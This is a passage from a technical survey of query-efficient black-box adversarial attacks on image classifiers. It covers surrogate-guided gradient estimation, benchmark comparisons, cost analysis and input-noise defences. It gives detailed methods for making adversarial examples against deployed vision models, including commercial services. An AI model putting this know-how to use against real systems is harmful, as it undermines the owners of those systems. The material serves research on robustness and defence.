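where n̂ has length one and p is the direction of the sum of those earlier estimates. This turns the step away from directions that the attack has already followed. Liu and colleagues argue that HopSkipJump moves as far as it can along each estimate and so exhausts it. The convergence theory of Cheng, Wu and Zhu points the same way for steps of ideal length. On MNIST, simply adding the old estimates made the attack worse, and subtracting them made it better.

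In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 5,000 queries, DBA-GP found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of about 12.3 from the original for 48% of 50 ImageNet images, compared with 6% for HopSkipJump and 2% for Sign-OPT. QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a smaller subspace, reached 36%. On VGG16, DBA-GP and QEBA both reached 36%, although DBA-GP's average error was much lower. With only 50 images, each one accounts for two percentage points.

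### A differentiable stand-in for the ray distance

In Sign-OPT, the natural prior is the gradient of the surrogate's own ray distance, r̂(θ). The attacker can measure r̂ by a binary search on the surrogate without querying the target, but cannot backpropagate through that search. Ma and colleagues solve this with a second function. For an untargeted attack, let

h(θ, λ) = the surrogate's score for the true class minus its highest other score, at x + λθ/‖θ‖.

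This is an ordinary function of the surrogate's outputs, so its gradient takes one backward pass. On the surrogate's boundary the two scores are equal, which means that

h(θ, r̂(θ)) = 0

for every direction near the current one. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

∇r̂(θ) = −∇h / (∂h/∂λ),

where ∇h is the gradient with respect to θ with λ held fixed at r̂(θ). As λ grows past the boundary, h falls from positive to negative, so ∂h/∂λ is normally negative and ∇r̂ points the same way as ∇h. The attacker needs only the direction and can ignore the denominator.

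The toy example, where h = 12 − 3a − 4b, confirms the formula. At θ = (1, 0) and λ = 4, the gradient of h with respect to θ is (0, −16) and ∂h/∂λ is −3. The formula then gives ∇r̂ = (0, −16/3), so turning θ towards b shortens the ray, as the single query had shown. The gradient must be taken at λ = 4, where the ray meets the boundary. At another distance, it would describe a surface that is not the boundary, and on a real network it could point in a different direction.

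Targeted attacks are harder because a ray that reaches the target class on the target model may never reach it on the surrogate. In that case, Ma and colleagues use the class that the surrogate predicts slightly beyond the target model's boundary. If that is still the true class, they use the first other class along the ray. Either way, the prior describes the boundary of a class other than the target, which probably makes it less reliable.

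### Projecting onto priors with few binary searches

Suppose the attacker has one prior p and q − 1 random directions, all perpendicular to one another and of length one. The best estimate of the gradient is its projection onto the space they span, as in score-based attacks, but measuring q slopes would take q additional binary searches. Ma and colleagues propose two approximations.

Prior-Sign-OPT uses the sign of every slope, including the one along the prior:

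ĝ = sign(slope along p) · p + Σᵢ sign(slope along uᵢ) · uᵢ.

Prior-OPT uses signs only for the random directions. It adds these up, scales the sum to length one, and calls the result w. The attacker then measures the slopes along p and w by binary search:

ĝ = (slope along p) · p + (slope along w) · w.

With q = 50 and 14 queries per search, a Prior-OPT estimate takes 14 + 49 + 2 × 14 = 91 queries, while Sign-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT each take 64. Each additional surrogate adds one search.

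The expected quality of these estimates follows from a short calculation. A sum of q perpendicular unit vectors with signs has length √q. If the signs are correct, its inner product with the unit gradient is the sum of the absolute cosines of the q vectors. A random direction has an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πD)), so Sign-OPT has an expected cosine of about √(2q/(πD)). If the prior has a cosine of α with the gradient, Prior-Sign-OPT's expected cosine is about

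[α + (q − 1) · √(1 − α²) · √(2/(πD))] / √q.

The prior contributes only α/√q to the cosine, because the estimate uses just the signs and so gives the prior the same weight as each random direction. Even a perfect prior (α = 1) gives a cosine of 0.14 at q = 50. For 32 by 32 colour images and q = 200, Ma and colleagues calculate that a prior with α above about 0.61 makes the estimate worse than Sign-OPT's.

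Prior-OPT avoids this, since the measured slopes set the weights. Its expected squared cosine is

α² + (1 − α²) · [2(q − 2)/π + 1] / (D − 1).

This table applies the formulas to a 224 by 224 colour image with q = 50. The last column is the square root of the expected squared cosine.

| α | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
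| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.101 |
| 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.300 |

According to Ma and colleagues, one prior improves on Sign-OPT if α² exceeds roughly 2/(πD), which here means an α of only 0.002, a value that a random direction typically reaches. However, this comparison holds q fixed and ignores the extra binary searches. With the same 91 queries, Sign-OPT can use 77 random directions, and the prior then needs an α of about 0.011 to break even, which is still low.

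### What the priors gained on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on each of eight target models. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on two of them, Inception-v4 and the transformer ViT. The surrogates were Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception for Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 and ConViT, another transformer, for ViT. Attacks with one surrogate used Inception-ResNet-v2 or ResNet-50.

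| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, 1,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | ViT, 1,000 | ViT, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 75.4 | 11.6 | 37.8 | 5.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 86.7 | 8.8 | 51.1 | 4.6 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 1 | 82.0 | 5.8 | 50.2 | 4.9 |
| Prior-OPT | 1 | 49.3 | 4.0 | 42.8 | 5.2 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 26.5 | 3.6 |

On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with a single surrogate ended at less than half of Sign-OPT's distance. On ViT, using ResNet-50 alone helped at first, but after 10,000 queries Prior-OPT's distance was larger than Sign-OPT's. Adding the transformer surrogate made it clearly smaller. Results were similar on the Swin Transformer, where Sign-OPT ended at 9.9 and Prior-OPT ended at 9.6 with ResNet-50, 4.9 with ConViT added, and 2.6 with five surrogates. On ResNet-101, which is architecturally similar to ResNet-50, one surrogate cut the distance from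 4.8 to 2.2, and four more reduced it only to 1.6.

A better starting point helps mainly early in the attack. After 1,000 queries on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT's distance was 22.9 when it started from a PGD example made on the surrogate, compared with 49.3 when it started from the best of 100 random directions. After 10,000 queries, the PGD start gave a slightly larger distance, 4.5 compared with 4.0.

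In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT generally outperformed Prior-Sign-OPT for about the first 5,000 queries and then fell behind. On Inception-v4 with one surrogate, it ended at 19.8 after 20,000 queries, compared with 16.3 for Sign-OPT and 11.7 for Prior-Sign-OPT. The formulas for a single estimate do not predict this reversal. It probably happens because Prior-OPT follows the surrogate so closely that it settles in a local minimum, a direction that no small change improves. Prior-Sign-OPT gives the surrogate little weight, so it explores more.

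### Adding momentum

Prior-OPT improves each gradient estimate but takes ordinary gradient steps. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds the kind of momentum that PARS uses in score-based search. The attack is called ARS-OPT, or PARS-OPT when it uses surrogates. It keeps the momentum in a second vector m alongside θ. One round of ARS-OPT has three steps.

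1. Compute a lookahead direction between the two, θ̃ = (1 − a)θ + am, with a between 0 and 1.
2. At θ̃, form the Sign-OPT estimate, scale it to length one, and measure the slope along it by binary search. The product of this slope and the unit vector is g₁.
3. Move from θ̃ a short way against g₁ to obtain the new θ, and move m against a rescaled copy, g₂.

The rescaling is needed because g₁ is too short on average. It is the projection of the gradient onto one line, and its expected value is the true gradient times the expected squared cosine. Dividing by that squared cosine gives

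g₂ = D / [2(q − 1)/π + 1] · g₁,

which equals the gradient on average. For a 224 by 224 image and q = 50, the factor is about 4,700. The estimate is therefore extremely noisy, and the attack moves m only a small fraction of g₂ at a time. PARS-OPT adds the measured slopes along the surrogate gradients to both estimates. It also estimates how much of the gradient the surrogates capture and adjusts the momentum accordingly, which takes further queries.

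Xu and colleagues prove that for a smooth, convex ray distance, the error of an idealised version of their method falls in proportion to 1/T² after T steps. Their corresponding bound for Sign-OPT falls as (ln T)/T. The version of their method that they run in practice uses estimates for several unknown quantities, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

The convexity assumption is a more basic problem. Because r depends only on the direction of θ, it stays constant as θ is lengthened. If r were convex, its gradient would stay constant too, but the gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of θ. So r can't be convex near any point where its gradient is nonzero. The theorem explains why the algorithm has this form, but experiments are needed to show whether acceleration helps an attack.

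The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for 1,000 ImageNet images, after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. "Coarse grid" means the random directions come from a grid of 56 by 56 pixels.

| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
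| ARS-OPT | 0 | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse grid | 0 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT, coarse grid | 2 | 3.45 | 8.33 | 3.85 | 4.80 |

Without surrogates, acceleration cut Sign-OPT's distance by almost two thirds in targeted attacks on Swin, but slightly increased the distance in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. With surrogates, acceleration always reduced the distance, though by only 2% in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. The gain there was larger earlier in the attack. After 2,000 queries, the accelerated PARS-OPT had reached a distance of 9.91, compared with 13.42 for the unaccelerated Prior-OPT.

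In untargeted attacks, adding two surrogates cut ARS-OPT's distance by more than half on both models. In targeted attacks, the surrogates made almost no difference, and nearly all the improvement came from acceleration. Xu and colleagues credit the lookahead with reducing the risk of local minima, which fits Prior-OPT's poor results in targeted attacks.

The coarse grid, which needs no surrogate model, gave the best targeted results in the table by a wide margin. Adding surrogates to the grid made targeted attacks worse. In untargeted attacks, PARS-OPT did better without the grid. Tiles had similarly made P-RGF worse when it had strong surrogates.

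Xu and colleagues also attacked a large vision transformer version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. After 10,000 untargeted queries, Sign-OPT had brought only 19.4% of the images within the usual ℓ2 budget, and ARS-OPT had brought 30.7%. With ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates, Prior-OPT reached 73.4% and PARS-OPT 78.8%. On this target, using surrogates therefore helped far more than adding momentum, even though neither surrogate was a CLIP model.

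## How do guided attacks compare with standard baselines under equal conditions?

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduced one of the attacks, and each used its own conditions. A fair comparison needs matching conditions and a measure of query use that does not improve when an attack fails on hard images.

### What has to match

For a fair comparison, the attacks need the same target model, images and goal. Targeted attacks also need the same method of picking the target class. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues use the class in the middle of the target model's ranking for each image, whereas Lord and colleagues drew the class at random. A class that the model already ranks second would usually be much easier to reach.

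The perturbation budget can matter more than the choice of attack. BlackboxBench allows an ℓ2 change of 3 on ImageNet, while Cheng and colleagues allowed 12.3 for 224-by-224-pixel images. Halving the budget roughly quadruples the queries an unguided search needs, so with a budget 4.1 times smaller it should need about 17 times as many. The query limit therefore has to suit the budget. Zheng and colleagues set the limit at 10,000 for untargeted attacks but 100,000 for targeted ones, because with 10,000 most targeted attacks would not have produced any adversarial examples.

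Success rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet images before any attack. If an attack fools it on half of the remaining images, the success rate is 50% of the correctly classified images, but 62% of all images when the original errors count as successes. BlackboxBench uses only correctly classified images, while Oe and colleagues used all images for Superpixel Attack.

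Step sizes are the hardest condition to equalise, because a step that suits one attack may be far too short for another. When Lord and colleagues gave P-RGF the settings of ODS-RGF, its median query count on ResNet-50 fell from 62 to 16. Zheng and colleagues use the settings recommended in each attack's own paper and search for reasonable ones where the paper gives none. This rule is reproducible, but settings chosen for one budget may not suit another. For NES, they list a step size of 2.55 under both norms. If pixels range from 0 to 255, this equals 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is a third of the ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 but only 1/300 of the ℓ2 budget of 3. If the code uses this value as the step length in both cases, NES takes very small steps relative to its ℓ2 budget, which could explain a weak result under that norm.

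Score-based and hard-label attacks need separate comparisons because they receive different information. Papers also evaluate them differently, counting queries for score-based attacks but usually measuring the remaining distance for hard-label ones.

### Why an average can rank attacks backwards

Papers usually average the number of queries over successful attacks only. Suppose attack A solves 90 of 100 images with 100 queries each. Attack B does the same and also solves the other 10 images, with 5,000 queries each. B is never worse than A, but its average is

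(90 × 100 + 10 × 5,000) / 100 = 590,

while A's average is 100. The table gives other measures for the same two attacks, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 100% |
| Average over successes | 100 | 590 |
| Median over successes | 100 | 100 |
| Average over images that both solve | 100 | 100 |
| Average over all images, with failures counted as 10,000 | 1,090 | 590 |
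| Total queries divided by number of successes | 1,211 | 590 |

B is ahead only on the success rate and the last two rows, and the last two rows depend on the limit. If the limit were 100,000, A's average over all images would rise to 10,090 without any change to either attack.

The median query count does not measure performance on the hardest images, and it can make an attack that fails often look more efficient than it is. If an attack fails on the hardest 40% of images, its median over successes is the query count at the 30th percentile of all images. Averaging over only the images that every attack solves removes this bias, but it also excludes the hard images, and adding a weak attack to the comparison shrinks the set further.

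A curve of success rate against number of queries shows all this information. In the example, both curves reach 90% at 100 queries, but only B's rises to 100% at 5,000. Readers can find the success rate at whatever query limit matters to them.

Two attacks' curves of success rate against query limit can cross. In the 2026 tests by Krone and colleagues on Inception-v3, Square Attack had the higher success rate at low query limits. RIBA, their attack based on reinforcement learning, overtook it on the harder images, although Square Attack still solved slightly more images within 10,000 queries (99.6% compared with 99.2%). Square Attack averaged 221 queries overall and RIBA averaged 239. The hardest 5% of images took Square Attack an average of 2,779 queries, so they account for about 139 of its overall average. Without each attack's hardest 5%, the averages would be roughly 86 for Square Attack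 and 143 for RIBA. The overall averages therefore don't show Square Attack's large lead on ordinary images or RIBA's lead on hard ones.

In the same experiments, Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16, a transformer, were about equally hard for SimBA to attack when failures are included. With each failure counted as 10,000 queries, SimBA averaged 2,849 queries on Inception-v3 and 2,888 on ViT-B/16. Averaging only the successful attacks gives 1,567 and 1,154 queries, which makes the transformer look easier to attack. That average leaves out SimBA's lower success rate on the transformer, which was 80.4% of images compared with 84.8% for Inception-v3.

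Defences can distort average query counts even more. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks on networks trained on adversarial examples took about as many queries as attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 but succeeded much less often. The averages cover only successful attacks, so on their own they would make adversarial training look ineffective.

### From collecting results to rerunning attacks

*Back in Black*, a 2021 survey by Mahmood and colleagues, notes that papers on new attacks often leave out comparisons with other leading attacks. The survey collects the published results of 20 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and lists the assumptions and constraints behind each success rate so that readers can tell which results are comparable. If two papers used different budgets, someone still has to run the attacks again to compare them.

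BlackboxBench compares attacks under equal conditions on a large scale. Its revised version covers 29 query-based attacks, of which 16 use scores and 13 use only labels, and 30 transfer attacks. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations, one for each combination of attack, dataset, target model, norm, and targeted or untargeted goal. Of these, 988 were of score-based attacks, 630 of hard-label attacks and 13,332 of transfer attacks. The total overstates the evidence on query efficiency because 89% of the evaluations involve transfer attacks, which never query the target.

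For query-based attacks, the benchmark uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. The targets include six CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, some adversarially trained. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.03 on both datasets, and the ℓ2 budget is 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

A thousand images are enough for most comparisons. Zheng and colleagues repeated the ImageNet tests on five random sets of 1,000 images, and the order of the attacks stayed the same. Their variance formula explains why. Every query count lies between 0 and 10,000, so the standard deviation is at most 5,000, and the standard error of an average over 1,000 images is at most 5,000/√1,000, or 158 queries. A success rate of 90% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point with 1,000 images and about 4 points with 50, the number Liu and colleagues used to test DBA-GP. Query counts for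 individual images vary far more than the averages. On some images, every attack failed or needed a great many queries, and Zheng and colleagues found that these images lay far from the target's decision boundary.

### Which attacks came out ahead?

The benchmark bases its overall ranking on attacks against ResNet-50 on ImageNet. MCG, which adapts a pretrained perturbation generator to the target model, was the best score-based attack for both targeted and untargeted goals, and P-RGF came close. Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter was the best attack that estimates gradients without a surrogate.

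Zheng and colleagues present these results in charts and give few exact figures in their text. The clearest numbers come from a test that varied the ℓ∞ budget. The table compares four common baselines with four attacks that use surrogates. A dash means the text gives no figure.

| Attack | Surrogate | Success at ε = 1/255 | Success at ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | no | – | 79% |
| Bandit attack | no | – | 100% |
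| SimBA | no | – | 100% |
| Square Attack | no | 31% | 100% |
| P-RGF | yes | – | 100% |
| BASES | yes | – | 100% |
| CG-Attack | yes | – | 100% |
| MCG | yes | 31% | 100% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the four attacks with surrogates do better than the others at every budget, but the figures support this only for budgets between the smallest and the largest. At 1/255, the highest success rate was 31%, reached by both MCG, which has a surrogate, and Square Attack, which does not. The Parsimonious Attack, which also has no surrogate, reached 27%. At 32/255, every attack except NES succeeded on every image.

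The evidence that surrogates save queries is stronger. When Zheng and colleagues raised the query limit in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ResNet-50, the success rates of MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack, which use surrogates, rose much faster than those of the other attacks. Almost all the attacks eventually reached a high success rate, so the surrogates mainly saved queries and did little to increase the number of images attacked successfully.

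P-RGF's position near the top matters because it needs only a surrogate's gradient, while MCG needs a pretrained generator. It also changes the history that the benchmark suggests, because P-RGF and Subspace Attack, which both combine queries with surrogates, first appeared in 2019. Zheng and colleagues say that attacks began to improve in both efficiency and success rate in 2022, when this kind of attack emerged, but they date P-RGF by its 2022 journal version.

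The benchmark does not show how useful output diversification is, because its 16 score-based attacks do not include SimBA-ODS, ODS-RGF or GFCS. It also omits TREMBA and LeBA. MCG's first place is therefore not evidence that it beats GFCS.

Among hard-label attacks, CISA (Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack) had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries in all four settings. It first makes an adversarial example on a surrogate, then shrinks the perturbation with steps that follow the surrogate's gradients. It also adjusts its step size and the spread of its random samples based on earlier query results. RayS, which searches over a discrete set of directions, was the best hard-label random search. The 13 attacks did not include Boundary-ODS or Prior-OPT, which are also surrogate-guided, so CISA has not been compared with them under these conditions.

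Sign-OPT did much worse in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues than in the tests by Ma and colleagues, and its adversarial images remained far from the originals even after many queries. The norm may be one reason, since Zheng and colleagues used ℓ∞ attacks for this comparison, whereas Ma and colleagues compared ℓ2 distances. The benchmark runs most attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one.

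### Newer target models

Zheng and colleagues measure how hard a target model is to attack by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate, with a higher ratio indicating a harder target. For most attacks, the ratio was higher on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3, from 2015, was about as hard as the newer models for several attacks, including the bandit attack and Sign-OPT, and sometimes harder.

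The ratio penalises failures only lightly. For the two attacks in the earlier example, it gives 111 for A and 590 for B, which still ranks them in the wrong order. Total queries per success would be a better measure because it includes queries spent on images the attack never solved.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the higher ratios to the shape of the decision boundary. In their plots, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 have fragmented boundaries, with many small regions of different classes near an image, while ConvNeXt and ViT have larger, unbroken regions. White-box attacks still broke all the newer models about as easily as the older ones, so adversarial examples exist within the budget, but black-box searches take longer to find them.

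For a guided attack, a poorly matched surrogate could also raise the ratio. The paper doesn't name the surrogates behind its query-based results, so the effect of the target's architecture is hard to separate from the effect of the match. The BlackboxBench leaderboard for transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 shows how large the effect of the match can be. Examples made with PGD fooled a Wide ResNet 62.1% of the time and PyramidNet-272 12.6% of the time. The choice of attack made less difference on the Wide ResNet, where success rates for six closely related attacks ranged from 55.7% to 73.8%.

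*RobustBlack* (2024) makes a similar point about BASES. Against the most robust ImageNet models, BASES had a success rate of 1.26%, which rose to 12.55% when the attacker used recent robust models as surrogates, so its results are hard to interpret without knowing which surrogates were used. The paper criticises BlackboxBench for not testing how new defences might help attackers in this way.

Surrogates also helped Xu and colleagues attack CLIP, a vision-language model, in 2025. Using two surrogates more than doubled the success rate of their accelerated attack on the same images and with the same query limit.

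### What a query count leaves out

A surrogate-based attack replaces some queries with other costs. Suppose that preparing the surrogate costs F, that the attacker has N images, and that each query costs p. If the surrogate reduces the queries per image from q₀ to q₁ but adds c in computing costs per image, it saves money when

F/N + c < p·(q₀ − q₁).

On Inception-v3, P-RGF without tiles needed 564 fewer queries per image than RGF. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 images, this saves about $0.85 per attacked image. If preparing a surrogate cost $100, for example, and computing cost nothing, the attacker would break even after attacking 119 images.

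For ImageNet classes, F is close to zero because anyone can download models that others have already trained on labelled images. For a private classifier with unusual classes, the attacker may have to collect and label images and train a surrogate, which could cost far more than the queries it saves.

Some attacks use queries for preparation. LeBA used roughly 300,000 queries on its first 1,000 images for Inception-v3, and the surrogate it had trained by then saved 32 queries on each later image. If the attacker had no use for the results on the first 1,000 images, it would take about 9,400 more images to save as many queries as those first images used.

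The attacks differ just as widely in how much computation they need. P-RGF computes one surrogate gradient per step, whereas BASES with 20 surrogates computes 200 for each query. MCG also retrains its generator and surrogate during the attack. Attacks without a surrogate can also need a lot of computation. RIBA updates its two parts 160 times in total after each query, though both parts are small.

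Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should account for local running time when they assess attack success. They find that some attacks could reach notably higher success rates when it is counted. A fast attack can use the time that a slow one takes for each query to run more steps or try more starting points.

Query counts also don't measure how long the attacker waits for answers. Krone and colleagues tested RIBA on CIFAR-10 with several perturbations per request. The attack took 107 requests on average with one perturbation per request, 24 with eight (up to 192 queries in total), and 13 with 64 (up to 832 queries). Large batches are therefore worthwhile if a service is slow or limits the number of requests, but not if it charges per image. NES, RGF and HopSkipJump can also send all the probes for one estimate together, although Krone and colleagues call this ability unique to RIBA.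 SimBA and Square Attack have to wait for each answer because it determines which image they change next.

### Can one ranking include attacks with and without surrogates?

Researchers disagree about whether these attacks belong in one ranking. Zheng and colleagues rank them together and name one overall leader. The argument for a single ranking is that a model's owner is equally exposed however the attacker found the adversarial example. Surrogate models for common image classes are free, so a robustness test that excludes them would underestimate what a real attacker can do.

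Krone and colleagues compare RIBA only with attacks that need no surrogate or pretraining. This makes it easier to tell which search is better, since all the attackers start with the same information. By contrast, if MCG beats Square Attack, the difference could come from MCG's search method or from its access to other models. That result is of little use to an attacker who has no suitable surrogate.

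Ranking guided attacks and baselines together is a reasonable way to measure risk if the ranking lists the surrogates, but it is poor evidence about search methods unless the baselines can use the same surrogates. When Suya and colleagues started Square Attack from transfer examples, it needed about a twentieth as many queries as the ordinary version had needed in Tashiro and colleagues' targeted ℓ∞ tests. BlackboxBench does not list such a hybrid among its 16 score-based attacks, so its charts probably overstate how much guided search improves on simple search with the same surrogate.

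A second missing baseline is an attack that uses the surrogates without any feedback from the target. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark, examines attacks that optimise an example on several surrogates and then refine it with a few queries. It argues that earlier tests of these attacks were systematically biased because they used overly favourable conditions and did not check whether the queries were necessary. It covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that combine different surrogates and targets.

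In targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, about three quarters of BASES's successes came from the first query, which used no feedback. Comparing attacks only on images that were not fooled by the first query would therefore better measure how well each attack uses its queries.

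## When do guided attacks lose their advantage?

In most of the results so far, the target returned exact scores and the attacker had a surrogate for the same task. Guidance helps less when either condition doesn't hold, and the target's owner can deliberately alter the scores.

### Surrogates that do not match the target

An untrained network is the extreme case of a poor surrogate, and ODS produced no variety in the target's outputs when it used one. It has as many logits as a trained network, but the row space of its Jacobian is unrelated to the target's gradient.

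However, the surrogate does not have to be trained on the target's classes. When Tashiro and colleagues ran Boundary-ODS with five ResNet-18 networks trained on 100 unrelated ImageNet classes, the result was much closer to the one with standard surrogates than to the one with plain noise. ODS can use these networks because it needs no label, whereas P-RGF and GFCS, as published, could not have used them because both need the surrogate's score for the true class.

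The standard surrogates in this comparison also had different architectures and far more training data. Results for single surrogates help separate the effects of these differences. The table gives median ℓ2 distances after 10,000 queries, always with ResNet-50 as the target.

| Surrogates | Training classes | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.30 | 27.05 |
| One ResNet-18 | 100 unrelated | 1.66 | 20.46 |
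| Five ResNet-18 | 100 unrelated | 0.98 | 8.39 |
| VGG19 | all 1,000 | 1.52 | 17.75 |
| MobileNetV2 | all 1,000 | 1.10 | 12.01 |
| ResNet-34 | all 1,000 | 0.79 | 7.89 |
| DenseNet-121 | all 1,000 | 0.76 | 7.44 |
| Four standard models | all 1,000 | 0.57 | 3.76 |

In untargeted attacks, one ResNet-18 surrogate trained without the relevant classes did almost as well as a VGG19 trained with them. A different architecture can therefore weaken an attack about as much as the wrong classes can. Five unrelated networks together beat either VGG19 or MobileNetV2 alone, so an attacker can partly make up for poor surrogates by training more of them.

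The score-based attack was more sensitive to the choice of surrogates. With the five unrelated surrogates, SimBA-ODS averaged 491 queries in untargeted attacks, compared with 242 with standard surrogates and 909 for SimBA-DCT, which uses none. In targeted attacks, it averaged 6,925 queries to SimBA-DCT's 7,114 and succeeded less often (94.7% compared with 97.0%). Tashiro and colleagues suspect that Boundary Attack, because it doesn't use scores, avoids the local optima that trap SimBA.

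Adversarial training of the target reduces the advantage of guided attacks more than a change of classes does. Against an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101, SimBA needed more queries with an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate than with no surrogate, and the median ℓ2 change rose from 6.38 to 10.15. A surrogate with similar robust training lowered the change to 4.93. Tashiro and colleagues note that robust models are mostly public, so an attacker can include some in the surrogate ensemble. That doesn't always restore the advantage, since BASES remained weak against the strongest ImageNet defences even with recent robust surrogates.

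Commercial services usually keep their training data secret, and few tests on them have been published. TREMBA and BASES both did well on Google Cloud Vision, but those attacks were untargeted, and the service labels everyday photographs, so ImageNet models are natural surrogates for it. These results are weak evidence of how well guided attacks would work on a private classifier with specialised classes.

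### How noise spoils a finite difference

Suppose the target adds independent noise to the loss at every query, with standard deviation s. The attacker's finite difference becomes

(L(x + σu) − L(x)) / σ + (n₁ − n₂) / σ,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two noise values. The error has a standard deviation of √2·s/σ. Without noise, a shorter probe gives a more accurate slope. With noise, shortening the probe makes the error grow without limit.

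A defender can produce this noise by disturbing the input. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every pixel value before classification. To first order, this shifts the loss by a random amount of typical size ν·‖∇L‖. A probe of length σ along a direction with cosine c to the gradient changes the loss by c·σ·‖∇L‖. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

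c·σ / (√2·ν),

and the length of the gradient cancels.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, a typical random direction has a cosine of 1/388. With ν = 0.01, the probe must have length 5.5 for its signal to equal the noise, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget of 5 that Byun and colleagues allow. A guided direction with a cosine of 0.1 produces a change about 39 times as large, so a probe of length 0.14 is enough. The attacker could also repeat each query and average the results, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of repeats, so a random direction would need about 1,500 times as many repeats to match the guided one.

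This predicts that guided search tolerates much more noise than unguided search. The numbers are rough because the loss is unlikely to be linear over the length of the noise vector, which is 3.9.

### Does guided search tolerate more noise?

Byun and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 250 ImageNet images, with up to 20,000 queries each. The table gives the success rates of five attacks that use no surrogate.

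| Attack | No noise | ν = 0.001 | ν = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| Bandit attack | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| SimBA | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% |

Noise of ν = 0.01 stopped most of these attacks and reduced the model's accuracy only from 76.13% to 75.47%. SimBA still worked fairly well under the weaker noise of ν = 0.001, as the formula suggests. With SimBA's usual step of 0.2, a random direction has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.36 for ν = 0.001 and 0.036 for ν = 0.01.

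A comparison of the two versions of SimBA mildly supports the prediction. If the low frequencies hold a quarter of the gradient's squared length, low-frequency directions have a cosine about four times that of random ones. After 5,000 queries with ν = 0.001, SimBA-DCT kept 49% of its noise-free success rate and SimBA kept 37%. At ν = 0.01 both failed, so a general assumption about images doesn't give enough signal to overcome that much noise.

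Byun and colleagues tested this most directly with Subspace Attack, which takes its directions from surrogate gradients. They found that input noise alone was not an effective defence against it when ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 were the surrogates. Earlier, P-RGF, which adds a surrogate to RGF, had tripled RGF's success rate against random transformations of the input. Both results agree with the prediction, although the Subspace Attack test used an ℓ∞ budget and the five attacks in the table used an ℓ2 budget.

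Noise became useful again when combined with adversarial training. Together, the two defences cut Subspace Attack's success from 100% to 42.4%, or to 16.4% excluding images that the model already misclassified. Gradients from ordinary surrogates probably have a lower cosine similarity to a robust target's gradient, which would bring the signal back down towards the noise level. Adversarial training also stops many attacks by itself, so the combined figure does not isolate this effect.

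Noise is a particular problem for P-RGF because it inflates the slopes along random directions that the method uses to estimate the gradient's length. With ν = 0.01 and probes of length 1, the estimated length would be about 5.6 times too large, so a surrogate with a true α of 0.1 would appear to have an α of 0.018. That is below the threshold of 0.026 for relying on the surrogate alone, so the attacker would use queries on random directions, which noise affects most.

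In hard-label attacks, noise matters most near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, noise with ν = 0.01 changed the label for 2.1% of clean images but for about a quarter of the attacks' queries. Label changes near the boundary also make binary searches fail.

Byun and colleagues argue that averaging is of limited use to an attacker, partly because the average output under noise differs from the noise-free output. For F(x) = x·x, averaging adds Dν² to the true value, but this amount is the same at every x, so it cancels in a finite difference and the example doesn't show that slopes become wrong. A better reason, supported by their experiments, is that averaging takes many queries. On CIFAR-10, they repeated each HopSkipJump query and took the most common label. At 10,000 queries in total, five repeats lowered success from 22.7% to 18.2%. At 200,000 queries, twenty repeats raised it from 31.0%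 to 46.6%. Averaging therefore works, but only for an attacker who can make a very large number of queries.

### Defences that alter the scores

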